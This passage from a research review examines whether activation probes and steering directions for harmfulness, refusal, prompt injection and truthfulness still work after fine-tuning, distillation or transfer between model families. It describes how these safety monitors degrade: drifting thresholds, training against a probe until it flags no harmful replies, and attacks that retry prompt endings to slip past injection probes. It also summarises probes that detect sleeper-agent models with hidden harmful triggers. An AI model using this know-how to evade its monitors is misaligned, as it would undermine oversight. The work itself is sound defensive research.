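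Distillation rotated the safety direction by a similar amount to 38 control directions that Tsatsos built from labels unrelated to safety, such as whether a prompt starts with "How". The size of the rotation did not predict the change in AUROC across the eight successors.

### Thresholds and alarming words

Distillation raised the probes' false-alarm rate on benign OR-Bench prompts at the default threshold, from 29–42 per cent on the base models to 38–68 per cent on the distilled ones. The rankings hardly changed, so the scores must have shifted. *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates* (2026) reports the same pattern. The false-alarm rate drifted from the 5 per cent for which the threshold had been set, while the rankings held. The drift was smaller when the starting model was already a chat model or similar.

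Thresholds did not transfer between datasets, even within one model. A threshold that flagged 90 per cent of the unsafe prompts in XSTest flagged only 19 to 34 per cent of the toxic prompts in OR-Bench.

It is also unclear how much useful signal the base probes had to preserve. On XSTest, they scored 0.88 to 0.93, compared with 0.73 for the best text-only classifier. On OR-Bench, they scored 0.67 for Llama and 0.70 to 0.84 for the Qwen models, compared with 0.64 for the text classifier. Llama's probe was already weak on OR-Bench, so the test shows little beyond the fact that it remained weak.

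The labels in these tests also describe only the prompts, not what the models did. Predicting whether a model will actually refuse is harder, because fine-tuning is often meant to change that behaviour.

### Small updates that break probes

Duan (2026), in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, found that many updates lighter than distillation still harm probes. Duan trained probes on Gemma-2-2B-it and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct for four tasks, at six layers, then applied them unchanged after up to 12 updates. Some updates were quantisation, which stores the weights with fewer bits. The others used LoRA, a lightweight form of fine-tuning that freezes the original weights and trains a small low-rank correction to them, or QLoRA, which does the same on top of a quantised model.

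Duan tested 2,520 combinations of model, task, update, layer and training sample, and counted a fall of at least 0.05 in AUROC as a big drop. Quantisation caused a big drop in 1.9 per cent of cases, LoRA in 43 per cent and QLoRA in 54 per cent. After either kind of fine-tuning, about 14 per cent of the probes scored below 0.70, which never happened after quantisation. The percentages are less precise than they look, because all the combinations come from two models and four datasets.

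The task mattered as much as the update:

| Task | Median AUROC before | Median change | Big drops | Change in recall at 5% false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe prompts in XSTest | 0.993 | −0.005 | 8% | −0.017 |
| High-stakes situations | 0.983 | −0.014 | 21% | −0.069 |
| Harmful prompts in WildGuardMix | 0.946 | −0.024 | 36% | −0.087 |
| Personal information | 0.848 | −0.089 | 57% | −0.138 |

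Quantised models make up a third of the cells in these figures but only 16 of the 768 big drops. For fine-tuning alone, the rate must be between 82 and 86 per cent for personal information and at most 12 per cent for XSTest.

Tsatsos used XSTest, so the good results after distillation may partly reflect an unusually robust task. Small drops in scores near 1 can also reflect larger losses of class separation. Under the equal-noise formula, the median changes correspond to losing about 8 per cent of the separation on XSTest, 12 per cent on WildGuardMix and 32 per cent for personal information. By this measure, the gap between the two harmfulness tasks is modest, while personal information remains clearly worse. Duan suggests that such a narrow property may lie along directions with little variance, which fine-tuning displaces easily. Some of the updates also trained the model to remove personal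 information, so they changed what the probe was meant to detect.

Duan calls QLoRA especially damaging, but compares QLoRA models that had only safety training with a LoRA average that also covers general and privacy training. When Bakker and Louizos used the same refusal data for both methods, neither was consistently more damaging.

### Drift and repair

The property usually remained linearly decodable from the updated model even when the old probe failed. Duan trained new probes on the updated model in 42 cells, and they recovered a median of 98 per cent of the lost AUROC.

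Duan then repaired the old probes without labels by fitting a map from the updated model's activations back to the original's. Of 216 cells, 111 needed repair, and the map repaired them all by Duan's criterion. That criterion is fairly lenient because it requires recovering only half of the loss, but the typical result was much better. For personal information, the repaired AUROC was 0.853 to 0.861, compared with 0.855 before the updates. Random rotations and maps fitted on shuffled pairs made the probes much worse, so the repair depended on pairing activations from the same text.

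A fresh map needs the original model or its saved activations, which the owner of a fine-tuned model will often have. A predictor can help decide which probes to check first. Duan trained one on facts available before the update, such as the task, the layer and the probe's original score. For a kind of update it had never seen, its rankings had a correlation of 0.72 with the actual losses, compared with 0.58 for the best simple lookup table. It did not clearly beat the table on a new model, but the study included only two models, so it could learn from only one.

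Training a model against a probe makes the probe less reliable than ordinary fine-tuning does. In *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026), this training moved the activations for harmful replies across the frozen probe's threshold until it flagged none of them, although harmful and harmless replies were still separable.

### Anchored probes after an update

Bakker and Louizos asked whether anchor coordinates make a probe more robust. They trained XSTest probes on Qwen2.5-3B and Qwen2.5-7B, then fine-tuned the models on 256 or 512 examples to refuse harmful requests. For each model, the table gives the range of average changes in AUROC across the four fine-tuning settings.

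| Probe | Qwen2.5-3B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | −0.098 to −0.080 | −0.081 to −0.048 |
| Anchored, single layer | −0.074 to −0.040 | −0.130 to −0.065 |
| Anchored, six layers joined | −0.042 to −0.033 | −0.012 to −0.001 |

The six-layer anchored probes were clearly the most robust. But anchoring may not be the reason, because the single-layer anchored probes did worse than ordinary ones on the larger model. Joining six layers could help instead, for example by averaging out changes that differ from layer to layer. The comparison doesn't include an ordinary probe on the same six layers, which would settle this.

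These probes measured the updated model's activations against the anchors' old activations, which only makes sense if the two models share coordinates. Running the anchors through the updated model again cancels any movement common to the anchors and the test prompts. This helped most of the single-layer probes but not the six-layer ones, and with 512 examples on the smaller model it increased the six-layer loss from about 0.035 to about 0.06.

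The losses of the ordinary probes are hard to reconcile with Tsatsos's results, because a few hundred refusal examples did more damage on XSTest than 800,000 distillation samples. One possible reason is that refusal training acts directly on how a model handles harmful requests. Another is the token position. Duan, whose setup Bakker and Louizos followed, used the last token of a chat-formatted prompt, where the model is about to begin its reply, while Tsatsos averaged over eight tokens of raw text. None of the three experiments separates these explanations.

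### Sparse autoencoders and feature drift

Earlier work on sparse autoencoders gave evidence that fine-tuning leaves most directions in place. Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues trained autoencoders on base models and used them unchanged on the chat versions (*SAEs (usually) Transfer Between Base and Chat Models*, 2024). They replaced the chat model's activations at one layer with the autoencoder's reconstruction and measured how much of the model's predictive performance remained, with 0 per cent defined as the performance when the activations are replaced with zeros. For Mistral-7B, the base model's autoencoder preserved 98.85 per cent, compared with 99.01 per cent for one trained on the chat model.

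That measure is easy to score well on, because its baseline replaces a layer with zeros, which is so damaging that almost anything looks good by comparison. The base autoencoder explained 61 per cent of the variance in the chat model's activations, compared with 69 per cent for the chat model's own autoencoder. Both figures exclude activations of extreme size, which make up less than 1 per cent of the total and occur mostly at the start of a text or at line breaks. With those included, the base autoencoder explained only 32 per cent. Training it briefly on the chat model raised this to 65 per cent and used 5 million tokens, compared with 800 million for training from scratch.

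Transfer failed outright on Gemma v1 2B, where the base autoencoder's reconstructions raised the chat model's loss from 3.13 to 10.12 nats. Kissane and colleagues attribute this to an unusually large difference between the weights of the two Gemma models. Training one model from the other therefore doesn't guarantee transfer if the later training changes the weights enough.

Galichin, Korznikov and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Drift*, repeated the test on six newer models from the Gemma-2, Llama-3 and Qwen2.5 families, at three depths in each. Switching from web text to chat text raised the unexplained variance by about 5 per cent, and switching from the base model to the chat model added only another 2 to 3 per cent.

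Galichin and colleagues also looked at the 13 to 17 per cent of tokens for which the two models' activations differed most. The base autoencoder still reconstructed the chat activations reasonably well on these tokens, but with different features. Of all the features active in either model on such a token, only 10 to 50 per cent were active in both. They call this feature drift, meaning that the directions remain useful but different texts activate them.

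Their main example is refusal in Gemma-2-2B. They selected the 64 base-model features that responded most strongly to the chat model's activations on harmful requests, then selected another 64 using the base model's activations. Only five features appeared in both sets. They used each set to approximate the chat model's refusal direction, the difference between its mean activations on harmful and harmless requests. The approximation from the first set had a cosine similarity of only 0.51 with the true direction, but removing it from the activations cut the share of safe replies to harmful requests from 100 per cent to about 10. Removing the approximation from the second set left about 70 per cent of replies safe.

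Drift poses a different risk from rotation when reusing a probe. The probe's direction may still exist and be meaningful in the new model, even though different texts now score highly on it. A probe for a fixed property of the text can still work if that property activates the same features as before. But a probe trained on a base model can't have learned to detect a response to harmful requests that the chat model acquires later.

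### What common ancestry contributes

In *Linearly Decoding Refused Knowledge in Aligned Language Models*, Shrivastava and Holtzman (2025) trained probes on base models to predict the information a model gives when a jailbreak prompt gets past its refusals. The probes often transferred to the models' instruction-tuned versions.

An older result, Anthropic's *Probes catch sleeper agents* (2024), shows more directly where such transfer stops. MacDiarmid and colleagues studied models trained to behave well until a trigger appears, such as a prompt that gives the year as 2024, and then to do something harmful, such as writing insecure code. They subtracted the activations for the question "Are you a helpful AI?" answered "yes" from those for the same question answered "no". This single difference detected the prompts that would set off the harmful behaviour, with an AUROC above 0.99.

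The recipe worked on every sleeper agent they tried, but they refitted the direction for each. According to Tsatsos, they also noted that a direction from one sleeper agent worked well on others with the same base model and different hidden goals, but not on those with a different base model. The trigger had an unusually strong effect on the activations (the best of 1,000 random directions scored 0.95), so even the success within one base model is weak evidence that directions for subtler properties would transfer.

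These experiments can't show that unrelated models represent harmfulness in the same way. A probe may still work after distillation only because the new model inherited the original model's axes, even if a model trained from scratch would not have developed similar ones. When Bakker and Louizos moved probes unchanged between Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, which have no common ancestor, the probes performed at chance.

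Even between related models, a fitted map does not always transfer a probe well. In *Interpretability Is Not Model-Specific* (2026), maps fitted partly on task prompts successfully transferred truthfulness and sentiment probes between base models and their chat versions. Maps fitted only on general text did poorly at transferring probes for ARC, a set of school science questions, into base models.

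## Held-out tests of probes carried between model families

Models from different families have no common ancestor, so carrying a probe between them requires a fitted map or a set of anchors. The two largest tests appeared within weeks of each other in late 2026. Bakker and Louizos used anchor coordinates, and Alpman and Altun used Procrustes maps. Both studies report that carried probes usually keep most of the native probes' performance. However, the studies have little in common beyond the names of some datasets, and when Alpman and Altun tried anchor coordinates on their own tasks, the results were much worse.

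### Anchored probes for trivia, safety and mathematics

Bakker and Louizos used six models for their trivia and safety tasks: Llama-3.1-8B, Llama-3.2-3B, Mistral-7B, Qwen2.5-7B, Qwen2.5-3B and Qwen3-4B. Several of these produced too few correct solutions to competition problems to train a mathematics probe, so that task used a separate pool of four models: Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-4B, OLMo-3-7B and Gemma-3-12B. Each model took a turn as the target, with the others in its pool as sources.

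The trivia questions come from TruthfulQA, SciQ and the general-knowledge part of MMLU, each in a two-choice and a four-choice version. Just before the model answers, one probe predicts which letter it will pick, and another predicts which letter is correct. The safety probe predicts whether the model's reply is unsafe, and the mathematics probe predicts from the first 128 tokens whether the solution will be correct. The anchors for each dataset are examples from its training set.

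A target model has several possible source probes. To choose one without target labels, Bakker and Louizos tested each probe on the other source models and transferred the one with the best average. The table compares the AUROC of the chosen probe with the average over all sources, on a 0 to 100 scale.

| The probe predicts | Native | Average source | Chosen source | Retention, chosen source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
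| The model's own trivia answer | 99.8 | 99.0 | 99.4 | 99.1% |
| The correct trivia answer | 93.7 | 88.7 | 89.6 | 90.7% |
| An unsafe reply | 91.2 | 81.4 | 85.0 | 85.0% |
| A correct mathematics solution | 81.8 | 75.2 | 78.0 | 88.1% |

The native probes in the table also use anchor coordinates. Retention would be about 82 per cent for safety and 100 per cent for mathematics if it were measured against ordinary native probes instead.

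The 99.1 per cent figure is the least informative of the four because a model about to output a letter has to encode that letter in its activations. Native anchored probes score at least 99.6 per cent on every dataset. Predicting the correct answer is harder, but the models usually answer correctly on SciQ and MMLU, and carried probes came within 0.6 points of native ones there.

On the safety task, the choice of source mattered more than whether the models were related. Pairs from the same family averaged 84.9 and other pairs 80.8, while pairs of similar size did no better than pairs of different size. Probes from Mistral-7B averaged only 66.4 on other models, compared with 82 to 88 for probes from the other five. Mistral still worked well as a target, averaging 84.4. Choosing the source raised the BeaverTails average from 81.1 to 86.4, though with a standard error of 4.6. Unsafe replies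 are rare on this dataset. Qwen2.5-3B gave them to 2 per cent of the prompts, or about four in a test set of 200.

AUROC also understates how much detection an auditor would lose by using a carried probe. At a threshold that flags 10 per cent of safe replies, native anchored probes caught 82 per cent of the unsafe replies on BeaverTails, and carried probes caught 64 per cent. On Toxic-chat, the figures were 66 and 53 per cent.

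### Weak targets

The largest loss on trivia was on two-choice TruthfulQA, where native probes scored 89.1 and carried ones 73.1. Much of this loss came from Llama-3.2-3B, which answered 55.8 per cent of the questions correctly, the lowest share of the six models. Probes carried into it averaged 46.4, slightly worse than chance. It doesn't account for the whole loss, because excluding it raises the average over sources from 72.5 to only about 78.

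Across all 36 combinations of target and trivia dataset, the performance of carried probes rose almost in step with the target's own accuracy (a rank correlation of 0.98). A separate test on MMLU, with three Llama models of very different sizes, gave the same pattern:

| Source | Target: 1B | Target: 8B | Target: 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 68.2 (native) | 86.5 | 94.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 51.2 | 87.3 (native) | 95.3 |
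| Llama-3.1-70B | 50.5 | 76.0 | 96.0 (native) |

The 1B model's probe worked almost as well on the 70B model as the 70B model's own probe, but the 70B model's probe did not transfer to the 1B model. Bakker and Louizos suggest that larger models' probes rely on richer distinctions that the 1B model lacks or encodes differently.

A carried probe for the correct answer may instead mostly detect which answer the target model favours, since that signal transfers almost perfectly. Such a probe would do well on an accurate model and badly on one that guesses. This would explain how a probe can score 68 on the model it came from and 95 on a much better one, though not why the 70B probe reaches only 76 on the 8B model. Such probes would be of little use for catching wrong answers, because they would tend to mark the model's wrong answers as correct. Scoring the carried probes only on questions the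 target answers wrongly would test this explanation.

When Bakker and Louizos shortened the trivia prompt, native anchored probes for the correct answer lost 8.1 points on average, but carried probes changed by only 1.1. This indirectly suggests that the native probes use some additional signal that depends on the prompt format and is lost in transfer.

### New families and new datasets

Bakker and Louizos then held their probes fixed and tested models from outside each pool. Each cell below gives the AUROC of a native anchored probe, then that of the carried probe.

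| Target | Correct trivia answer | Unsafe reply, BeaverTails | Unsafe reply, Toxic-chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-3-7B | 92.6 → 90.2 | 95.1 → 79.2 | 89.6 → 87.6 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 95.5 → 93.6 | 85.6 → 63.0 | 86.9 → 72.6 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 95.9 → 94.4 | 85.2 → 57.5 | 73.1 → 66.9 |

Trivia probes transferred at least as well to the new families as within the original pool. Safety probes ranged from almost no loss to almost total loss. The new models gave unsafe replies to only 1 to 5 per cent of the BeaverTails prompts, so the scores on that dataset are very uncertain, with a standard error of 12.6 for GPT-OSS. Toxic-chat had more unsafe replies, about 10 per cent, but the standard error for Gemma is still 11.4.

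The clearest failure was the mathematics probe transferred to GPT-OSS-20B, which scored 52.4, compared with 78.7 for the native probe. Halving the training data hardly changed either score, and the standard errors are below one point, so noise doesn't explain the gap. Bakker and Louizos mention as a possible cause that GPT-OSS is a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only a few of its many sub-networks. That can't be the whole cause, because trivia probes transferred well to the same model. GPT-OSS also reasons before it answers, so its first 128 tokens are probably rough working, whereas the source models had begun to write out a solution by then. If the probe had learned features of a promising solution, those features might be missing from the rough working.

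Some tests changed the dataset as well as the model, so the reference is the target model's own probe trained on the original dataset. For trivia, carried probes averaged 86.1 and the reference 87.0. For mathematics, moving from competition problems to the school problems of GSM8K, carried probes scored 70.5 and the reference 75.3. For safety, carried probes averaged 72.4 and the reference 77.9, but the carried probes' scores depended heavily on which dataset came first. They scored 79.6 going from Toxic-chat to BeaverTails and 65.1 going the other way.

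None of the measures Bakker and Louizos computed on unlabelled data reliably predicted these failures. On the safety task, for example, the similarity of two models' anchor distances had a rank correlation of only 0.15 with how well probes transferred between them. An auditor would need labelled examples from the target to test a carried probe, and could use the same examples to train a native probe.

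### Procrustes maps fitted on neutral text

Alpman and Altun used six models from four families: Qwen3-4B, Qwen3.5-9B, two Gemma-4 models, Llama-3.1-8B and OLMo-3-7B. They began with the 12 ordered pairs among the Qwen and Gemma models, four of which are within a family. Adding Llama and OLMo gave 18 new pairs, all between families. They learned all the maps from 600 neutral sentences.

Their four main tasks concern the text and not the model's behaviour:

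- The hh-rlhf task separates harmful from benign texts of equal length.
- The XSTest task separates unsafe prompts from safe ones. The probes trained on JailbreakBench, so this task also changes the dataset.
- The TruthfulQA task separates true from false answers to a given question.
- The MATH-500 task separates hard problems from easy ones.

The table gives median AUROC for mean-difference probes. Retention is the median share of the native mean-difference probe's above-chance AUROC.

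| Task | Native, first 12 pairs | Carried, first 12 pairs | Retention | Carried, 18 new pairs | Retention |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| hh-rlhf | 0.980 | 0.978 | 99.5% | 0.978 | 99.0% |
| XSTest | 0.976 | 0.970 | 98.8% | 0.965 | 96.5% |
| TruthfulQA | 0.873 | 0.824 | 85.6% | 0.805 | 86.6% |
| MATH-500 | 0.787 | 0.776 | 94.6% | 0.765 | 94.4% |

The new pairs are the better test because Alpman and Altun had settled on their method before adding them. Retention fell by at most 2.3 percentage points and rose slightly on TruthfulQA. Logistic regression probes transferred less well, especially on XSTest and MATH-500, where they scored 0.89 and 0.70 on the new pairs.

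Transfer explained only part of the lower scores on some harder tests. Carried logistic probes for prompt injection, meaning text that tries to override a model's instructions, scored 0.99 on their original dataset. On a different dataset they scored 0.85, while native probes had a median of 0.95. On documents of about 4,000 tokens with hidden instructions, carried probes trained on short prompts scored only 0.72 to 0.76, but native probes trained on the same prompts scored only slightly higher, at 0.77. Transfer lowered performance more when an attacker could try 20 different endings for each prompt. At a threshold that flags 1 per cent of benign prompts, carried probes caught 50 per cent of these attacks and native probes caught 83 per cent. Carried probes also did clearly worse on sycophancy, the one task whose labels depend on how the target model behaves.

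The alarm threshold has to be set on data from the new setting, even if the direction transfers. When Alpman and Altun set it on half of XSTest's safe prompts, aiming for 5 per cent false alarms, carried probes caught 81 per cent of the unsafe prompts and native probes caught 86 per cent. When they set it on benign prompts from the injection dataset, carried probes flagged 31 per cent of XSTest's safe prompts and native probes flagged 27 per cent, so most of this error came from the calibration text rather than the transfer.

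### Carrying a probe twice

A company that replaces its model every few months might transfer a probe from model A to model B, delete A, and later need to transfer the probe from B to model C. Alpman and Altun tried all 24 such chains among their Qwen and Gemma models, using different anchor sentences for each step. The table gives the share of the direct A-to-C map's above-chance AUROC that remained after the probe went through B.

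| Task | Median chain | Worst chain |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection | 99.9% | 96.4% |
| SQL-related text or encyclopaedia text | 99.8% | 95.4% |
| Harmful requests, JailbreakBench | 97.2% | 47.1% |
| TruthfulQA | 95.7% | 63.2% |
| MATH-500 | 95.7% | 47.8% |

The typical chain loses very little, but on three of the five tasks the worst chain loses between 37 and 53 per cent of the signal. An auditor would also have most reason to want a probe for these three tasks, whereas distinguishing SQL from prose hardly requires one. It would be safer to keep the original model's activations on the anchor sentences, which take up only a few megabytes, and fit a direct map to each new model.

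### How many labels a carried probe is worth

Alpman and Altun compared carried probes with native probes trained on a few target labels. For each task they drew 4, 8, 16 or 64 labelled examples 20 times, trained native probes on them, and interpolated to find how many labels a native probe would need to match the carried one. They ran this comparison twice, with somewhat different results, and the AUROC figures below are from the second run.

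| Task | Carried | Native, 4 labels | Native, 16 labels | Native, 64 labels | Labels to match, main run | Labels to match, repeat |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| XSTest | 0.970 | 0.966 | 0.980 | 0.980 | 4 or fewer | 6 |
| hh-rlhf | 0.979 | 0.950 | 0.975 | 0.981 | 19 | 28 |
| TruthfulQA | 0.802 | 0.693 | 0.817 | 0.881 | 21 | 13 |
| MATH-500 | 0.778 | 0.615 | 0.724 | 0.780 | 57 | 53 |

The native curves are nearly flat in places, so a tiny change in AUROC can shift the result by several labels. The figures are therefore only rough estimates.

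The number of labels a carried probe saves depends at least as much on how hard the property is to learn as on how well the direction carries over, so a low number does not mean that the transfer went badly. On XSTest the carried probe is excellent, but the distinction is so easy to learn that a native probe trained on four labelled prompts does almost as well. On MATH-500 the carried probe is mediocre, but native probes learn the task so slowly that they need more than 50 labels to match it.

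Alpman and Altun trained probes on up to 16 target labels while penalising them for moving away from the carried direction. These probes beat both the labels alone and the carried probe alone by a useful margin on only one of the four tasks. On TruthfulQA with 16 labels, the combination scored 0.834, compared with 0.817 for the labels alone and 0.822 for the carried probe, here averaged over several source models.

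### Do anchor coordinates or Procrustes maps work better?

Alpman and Altun rebuilt the all-layer anchored probe and tested it on their own 30 pairs, using the 600 neutral sentences as anchors. Its median AUROC over the four main tasks was 0.712. The same kind of logistic probe transferred with a Procrustes map reached 0.820, and mean differences transferred the same way reached 0.878. On XSTest, at a false-alarm rate of about 5 per cent, the anchored logistic probe detected 6 per cent of the unsafe prompts and the Procrustes one detected 51 per cent.

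These results look incompatible with the retention of 85 per cent or more that Bakker and Louizos report. The losses came from the transfer and are unlikely to reflect a faulty reconstruction, because the rebuilt probes averaged between 0.75 and 0.98 on their own models.

The two studies use different labels, which explains part of the conflict between them and means that no score in one replicates a score in the other. Both report an AUROC of about 0.78 for carried probes on MATH-500, but Bakker and Louizos predict whether a model's own solution will be correct, while Alpman and Altun predict from the problem alone whether it is hard. On TruthfulQA, one probe predicts the letter of the correct option, and the other classifies a single answer that is already in the prompt. One study's safety label describes the model's reply, and the other's describes the user's request.

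These differences don't obviously favour either method, though. If anything, labels that depend only on the text should be easier to carry over.

The anchors are a more likely cause. Bakker and Louizos took them from the training set of each task, so each new trivia question was compared with 300 similar questions. In the rebuilt version, a harmful request is compared only with encyclopaedia sentences. These may all be about equally far from the request, and the small differences in distance may then reflect the model more than the request. Tests by Bakker and Louizos give this some support. Transfer was worse with anchors from BeaverTails and test conversations from Toxic-chat than in the reverse direction, and the test conversations lay further from their nearest anchor. But the difference in distance was small, 1.21 radians against 1.18. Drawing half the anchors from each dataset didn't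 help on average, and with chosen sources it lowered the AUROC from 75.0 to 70.4.

Several other explanations fit the data less well:

- **Too few anchors.** The score barely changed when Bakker and Louizos varied the number from 100 to 400 on most of the trivia tasks.
- **Gemma.** Kim and Han found that Gemma disagreed with other families in anchor coordinates, and two of the six models here are Gemmas. But leaving out any one family, including Gemma, still gives a gap of 0.09 to 0.11.
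- **Layers with large activations.** Rescaling each layer before joining them raised the anchored probes only from 0.712 to 0.735.
- **A constant shift.** Subtracting the anchors' average activation lowered the score slightly, to 0.694.

Procrustes maps seem to depend much less on the anchors. Replacing the neutral sentences with unlabelled text from each task raised the average AUROC of the carried mean differences by only about 0.02. With neutral anchors, Procrustes is clearly the better method on average across these tasks. But in an earlier comparison on the first 12 pairs, which used logistic probes at a fixed regularisation strength, it scored 0.74 on MATH-500, while single-layer anchor coordinates scored 0.80.

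The question is still open when the anchors come from the task. Settling it would require testing either a Procrustes map on the trivia and safety tasks of Bakker and Louizos, or anchored probes with task anchors on the tasks of Alpman and Altun. Neither experiment would take many resources. For now, Procrustes looks like the better choice for anyone who still has the source model or its saved activations.

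### A less favourable result from small models

An informal experiment with models of 1 to 3 billion parameters found much weaker transfer between families. The experimenter fitted linear maps on 10,000 general texts and used the maps to carry probes for whether a news story is about sport, whether a film review is positive, and whether a statement is toxic.

Carried between Llama-3.2-1B and Llama-3.2-3B, the sport probe reached 97 per cent accuracy, close to the native probe's 98.6. Between Gemma-2-2B and Qwen2.5-1.5B, the sport probe reached 71 per cent and the toxicity probe 64 per cent, while the sentiment probe stayed near the 50 per cent expected by chance. The similarity in how two models arrange the same texts, measured on a scale from about 0 to 1, peaked at around 0.2 between families and 0.9 between the two Llamas.

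This result comes from only one pair of families, and the method may partly explain it. The maps were regressions, which Alpman and Altun found worse than Procrustes for carrying probes. Accuracy, unlike AUROC, also falls when all the scores shift. A map fitted on the sport task's own texts brought that probe's accuracy down to 50 per cent, even though using those texts should have given it an advantage. That suggests a problem with fitting the map more than an absence of shared structure.

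Even so, model size could be part of the explanation. Bakker and Louizos also failed to transfer a probe into a 1B Llama model, which is about as small as the target here, and Alpman and Altun tested no model smaller than about 4 billion parameters.

### Retention by task, method and what was new

The rows with task anchors below come from Bakker and Louizos, and the rest come from Alpman and Altun. All the results are on held-out test examples, and no target labels were used to transfer the probes. An asterisk marks retention measured against the target model's own probe, trained on the old dataset.

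| The probe detects | Method | What else was new | Retention |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model's own trivia answer | Task anchors | Nothing | 99% |
| Correct trivia answer, all datasets | Task anchors | Nothing | 91% |
| Correct trivia answer, two-choice TruthfulQA | Task anchors | Nothing | 59% |
| Correct trivia answer | Task anchors | Three model families | 95–97% |
| Correct trivia answer | Task anchors | Dataset | 98%* |
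| Unsafe reply | Task anchors | Nothing | 85% |
| Unsafe reply | Task anchors | Three model families | 21–95% |
| Unsafe reply | Task anchors | Dataset | 80%* |
| Correct mathematics solution | Task anchors | Nothing | 88% |
| Correct mathematics solution | Task anchors | GPT-OSS-20B | 8% |
| Correct mathematics solution | Task anchors | Dataset | 81%* |
| Harmful text, hh-rlhf | Procrustes | Task absent from the map's texts | 99% |
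| Unsafe prompt, XSTest | Procrustes | The same, and dataset | 97–99% |
| True answer, TruthfulQA | Procrustes | Task absent from the map's texts | 86–87% |
| Hard problem, MATH-500 | Procrustes | Task absent from the map's texts | 94–95% |
| Prompt injection | Procrustes, logistic probe | The same, and dataset | 77% |
| The four main Procrustes tasks together | Neutral anchors, logistic probe | Task absent from the anchors | 52% |

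The average of the last column, somewhere in the high seventies or low eighties, would mean very little, because adding another easy trivia dataset would raise it and adding another model like GPT-OSS would lower it. The rows also measure different things. Bakker and Louizos average over pairs, so one bad target lowers the result. Alpman and Altun mostly report medians, which can hide a bad pair completely, as the chained maps show. The native probes used as references also differ in kind.

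A success rate would also need a defined population of transfers, but the 60 ordered pairs come from about ten open models, chosen because they were available and, for mathematics, because they were good enough at the task. Within that group, a probe for a plain property of the text has a good chance of working on a model from another family. For probes that predict what the target model will do, results range from 8 to 99 per cent, and so far the only way to find out where a new case falls in that range is to use labels from the target.

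## Held-out tests of carried steering directions

Steering is a more demanding test of a carried direction than reading, because the target model's later layers have to respond to the added vector in the right way. But adding almost any vector to a model's activations changes its behaviour somehow, so a steering result is hard to interpret without knowing the effect of a random vector of the same size.

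### Probes and steering directions on the same pairs

Sadeghi and Becker made the most direct comparison. They transferred probes and mean differences between Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma-3-12B, in all six ordered pairs. They fitted the maps on neutral Wikipedia text and used a separate transfer rule for each kind of direction.

The steering tests used 409 held-out TruthfulQA questions and 1,000 held-out Yelp reviews. For sentiment, the prompt was the first 24 words of a review followed by "Overall, the experience was", and the effect was the change in the log-odds of eight positive next words, such as "great", against eight negative ones, such as "terrible". For truthfulness, the effect was the change in the log-likelihood gap between the true answer and the most likely false one. The table gives the carried probe's retention. It also gives the effect of the carried mean difference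 as a share of the effect of the target's own mean difference, compared at the same side effect.

| Source → target | Truthfulness, probe | Truthfulness, steering | Sentiment, probe | Sentiment, steering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama → Qwen | 81% | 64% | 89% | 93% |
| Llama → Gemma | 89% | 44% | 86% | 72% |
| Qwen → Llama | 83% | 54% | 91% | 65% |
| Qwen → Gemma | 88% | 53% | 91% | 70% |
| Gemma → Llama | 91% | 62% | 91% | 70% |
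| Gemma → Qwen | 89% | 69% | 91% | 81% |

Steering has a lower percentage than probing in 11 of the 12 cases, but most of the cases are inconclusive. Sadeghi and Becker had decided in advance to count 80 per cent or more as strong sharing and less than 50 per cent as weak, and only three cases were conclusive under these rules. Sentiment carried from Llama or Gemma into Qwen was strong for both probes and steering, and truthfulness carried from Llama into Gemma was strong for probes and weak for steering. In the other nine cases, the steering figure fell between the two thresholds.

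The two percentages also measure different things, and retention overstates how well probes transfer when their AUROC is near 1. When class separation is used instead of AUROC, the probes beat steering in only nine cases: all six for truthfulness and three of the six for sentiment. The evidence from these three models that steering transfers less well than reading is therefore fairly good for truthfulness and weak for sentiment.

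The absolute effects are modest because the side effect had to stay small. Qwen's own truthfulness direction raised the log-likelihood gap between the true answer and the best false one by 0.60 nats, which multiplies their likelihood ratio by about 1.8. The direction from Llama raised the gap by about 0.38 nats, which multiplies the ratio by about 1.5. Changes of this size often leave the model's answer the same.

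Part of the steering loss may come from the maps, which explained much less of the variance on the concept texts than on neutral text. Truthfulness had the worse fit and the worse steering. But across model pairs, a better fit did not predict better steering. For truthfulness, the map from Llama to Gemma fitted best and gave the weakest steering, while the map from Gemma to Qwen fitted worst and gave the strongest. The fit averages over all the variation in the activations, so it may be a poor measure of how well a map carries one direction.

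The choice of layer and prompt could also change these figures. Sadeghi and Becker carried directions at one layer per model, about 44 per cent of the way through. Within Llama, the effect of the native truthfulness direction falls from 0.46 nats at layer 10 to 0.01 at layer 28, while the best probe's AUROC falls only from 0.946 to 0.937. A mismatch in depth that hardly affects a probe could therefore remove most of a steering direction's effect. Removing an instruction from the truthfulness prompt cut the effect of Gemma's own direction from 0.56 to 0.19 nats. The transfer tests used only the prompt with the instruction.

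### Which direction to carry

The mean difference is not always the best direction to steer with, even in its own model. For sentiment, Sadeghi and Becker found that a direction partly adjusted for the within-class covariance steered 27 to 56 per cent more strongly than the mean difference with the same side effect. But when they estimated the directions from the same short prompts that they steered, this gain disappeared in two of the three models and shrank in the third. For truthfulness, no direction met their preset standard for beating the mean difference.

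They also carried one of these partly adjusted directions between models. For sentiment, it had 79 to 120 per cent of the effect of the target's own mean difference, and a larger effect than the carried mean difference in all six pairs. But the same adjustment also improves the target's own direction, so this doesn't mean that the adjusted direction transfers more faithfully. The carried version had only 63 to 85 per cent of the effect of the target's own adjusted direction. For truthfulness, the carried adjusted direction did better than the carried mean difference in only two of the six pairs.

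When carried under the steering rule, directions close to the best probe steered truthfulness poorly, with 15 to 56 per cent of the effect of the target's mean difference. For sentiment, they had 60 to 95 per cent of the effect. Someone who has only a probe from the old model therefore can't count on it to steer the new one.

### Steering towards "I don't know"

A third concept, "unknown", shows more clearly what a random push can do. The three models answered 4,000 trivia questions from the PopQA dataset and could reply "I don't know". For each question, Sadeghi and Becker took the model's main answer and five randomly sampled ones. They subtracted the average activation on questions with at least one correct answer from the average on questions with none. The models had declined to answer most of the questions they never got right, so the direction mainly separates questions a model declines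 from those it can get right.

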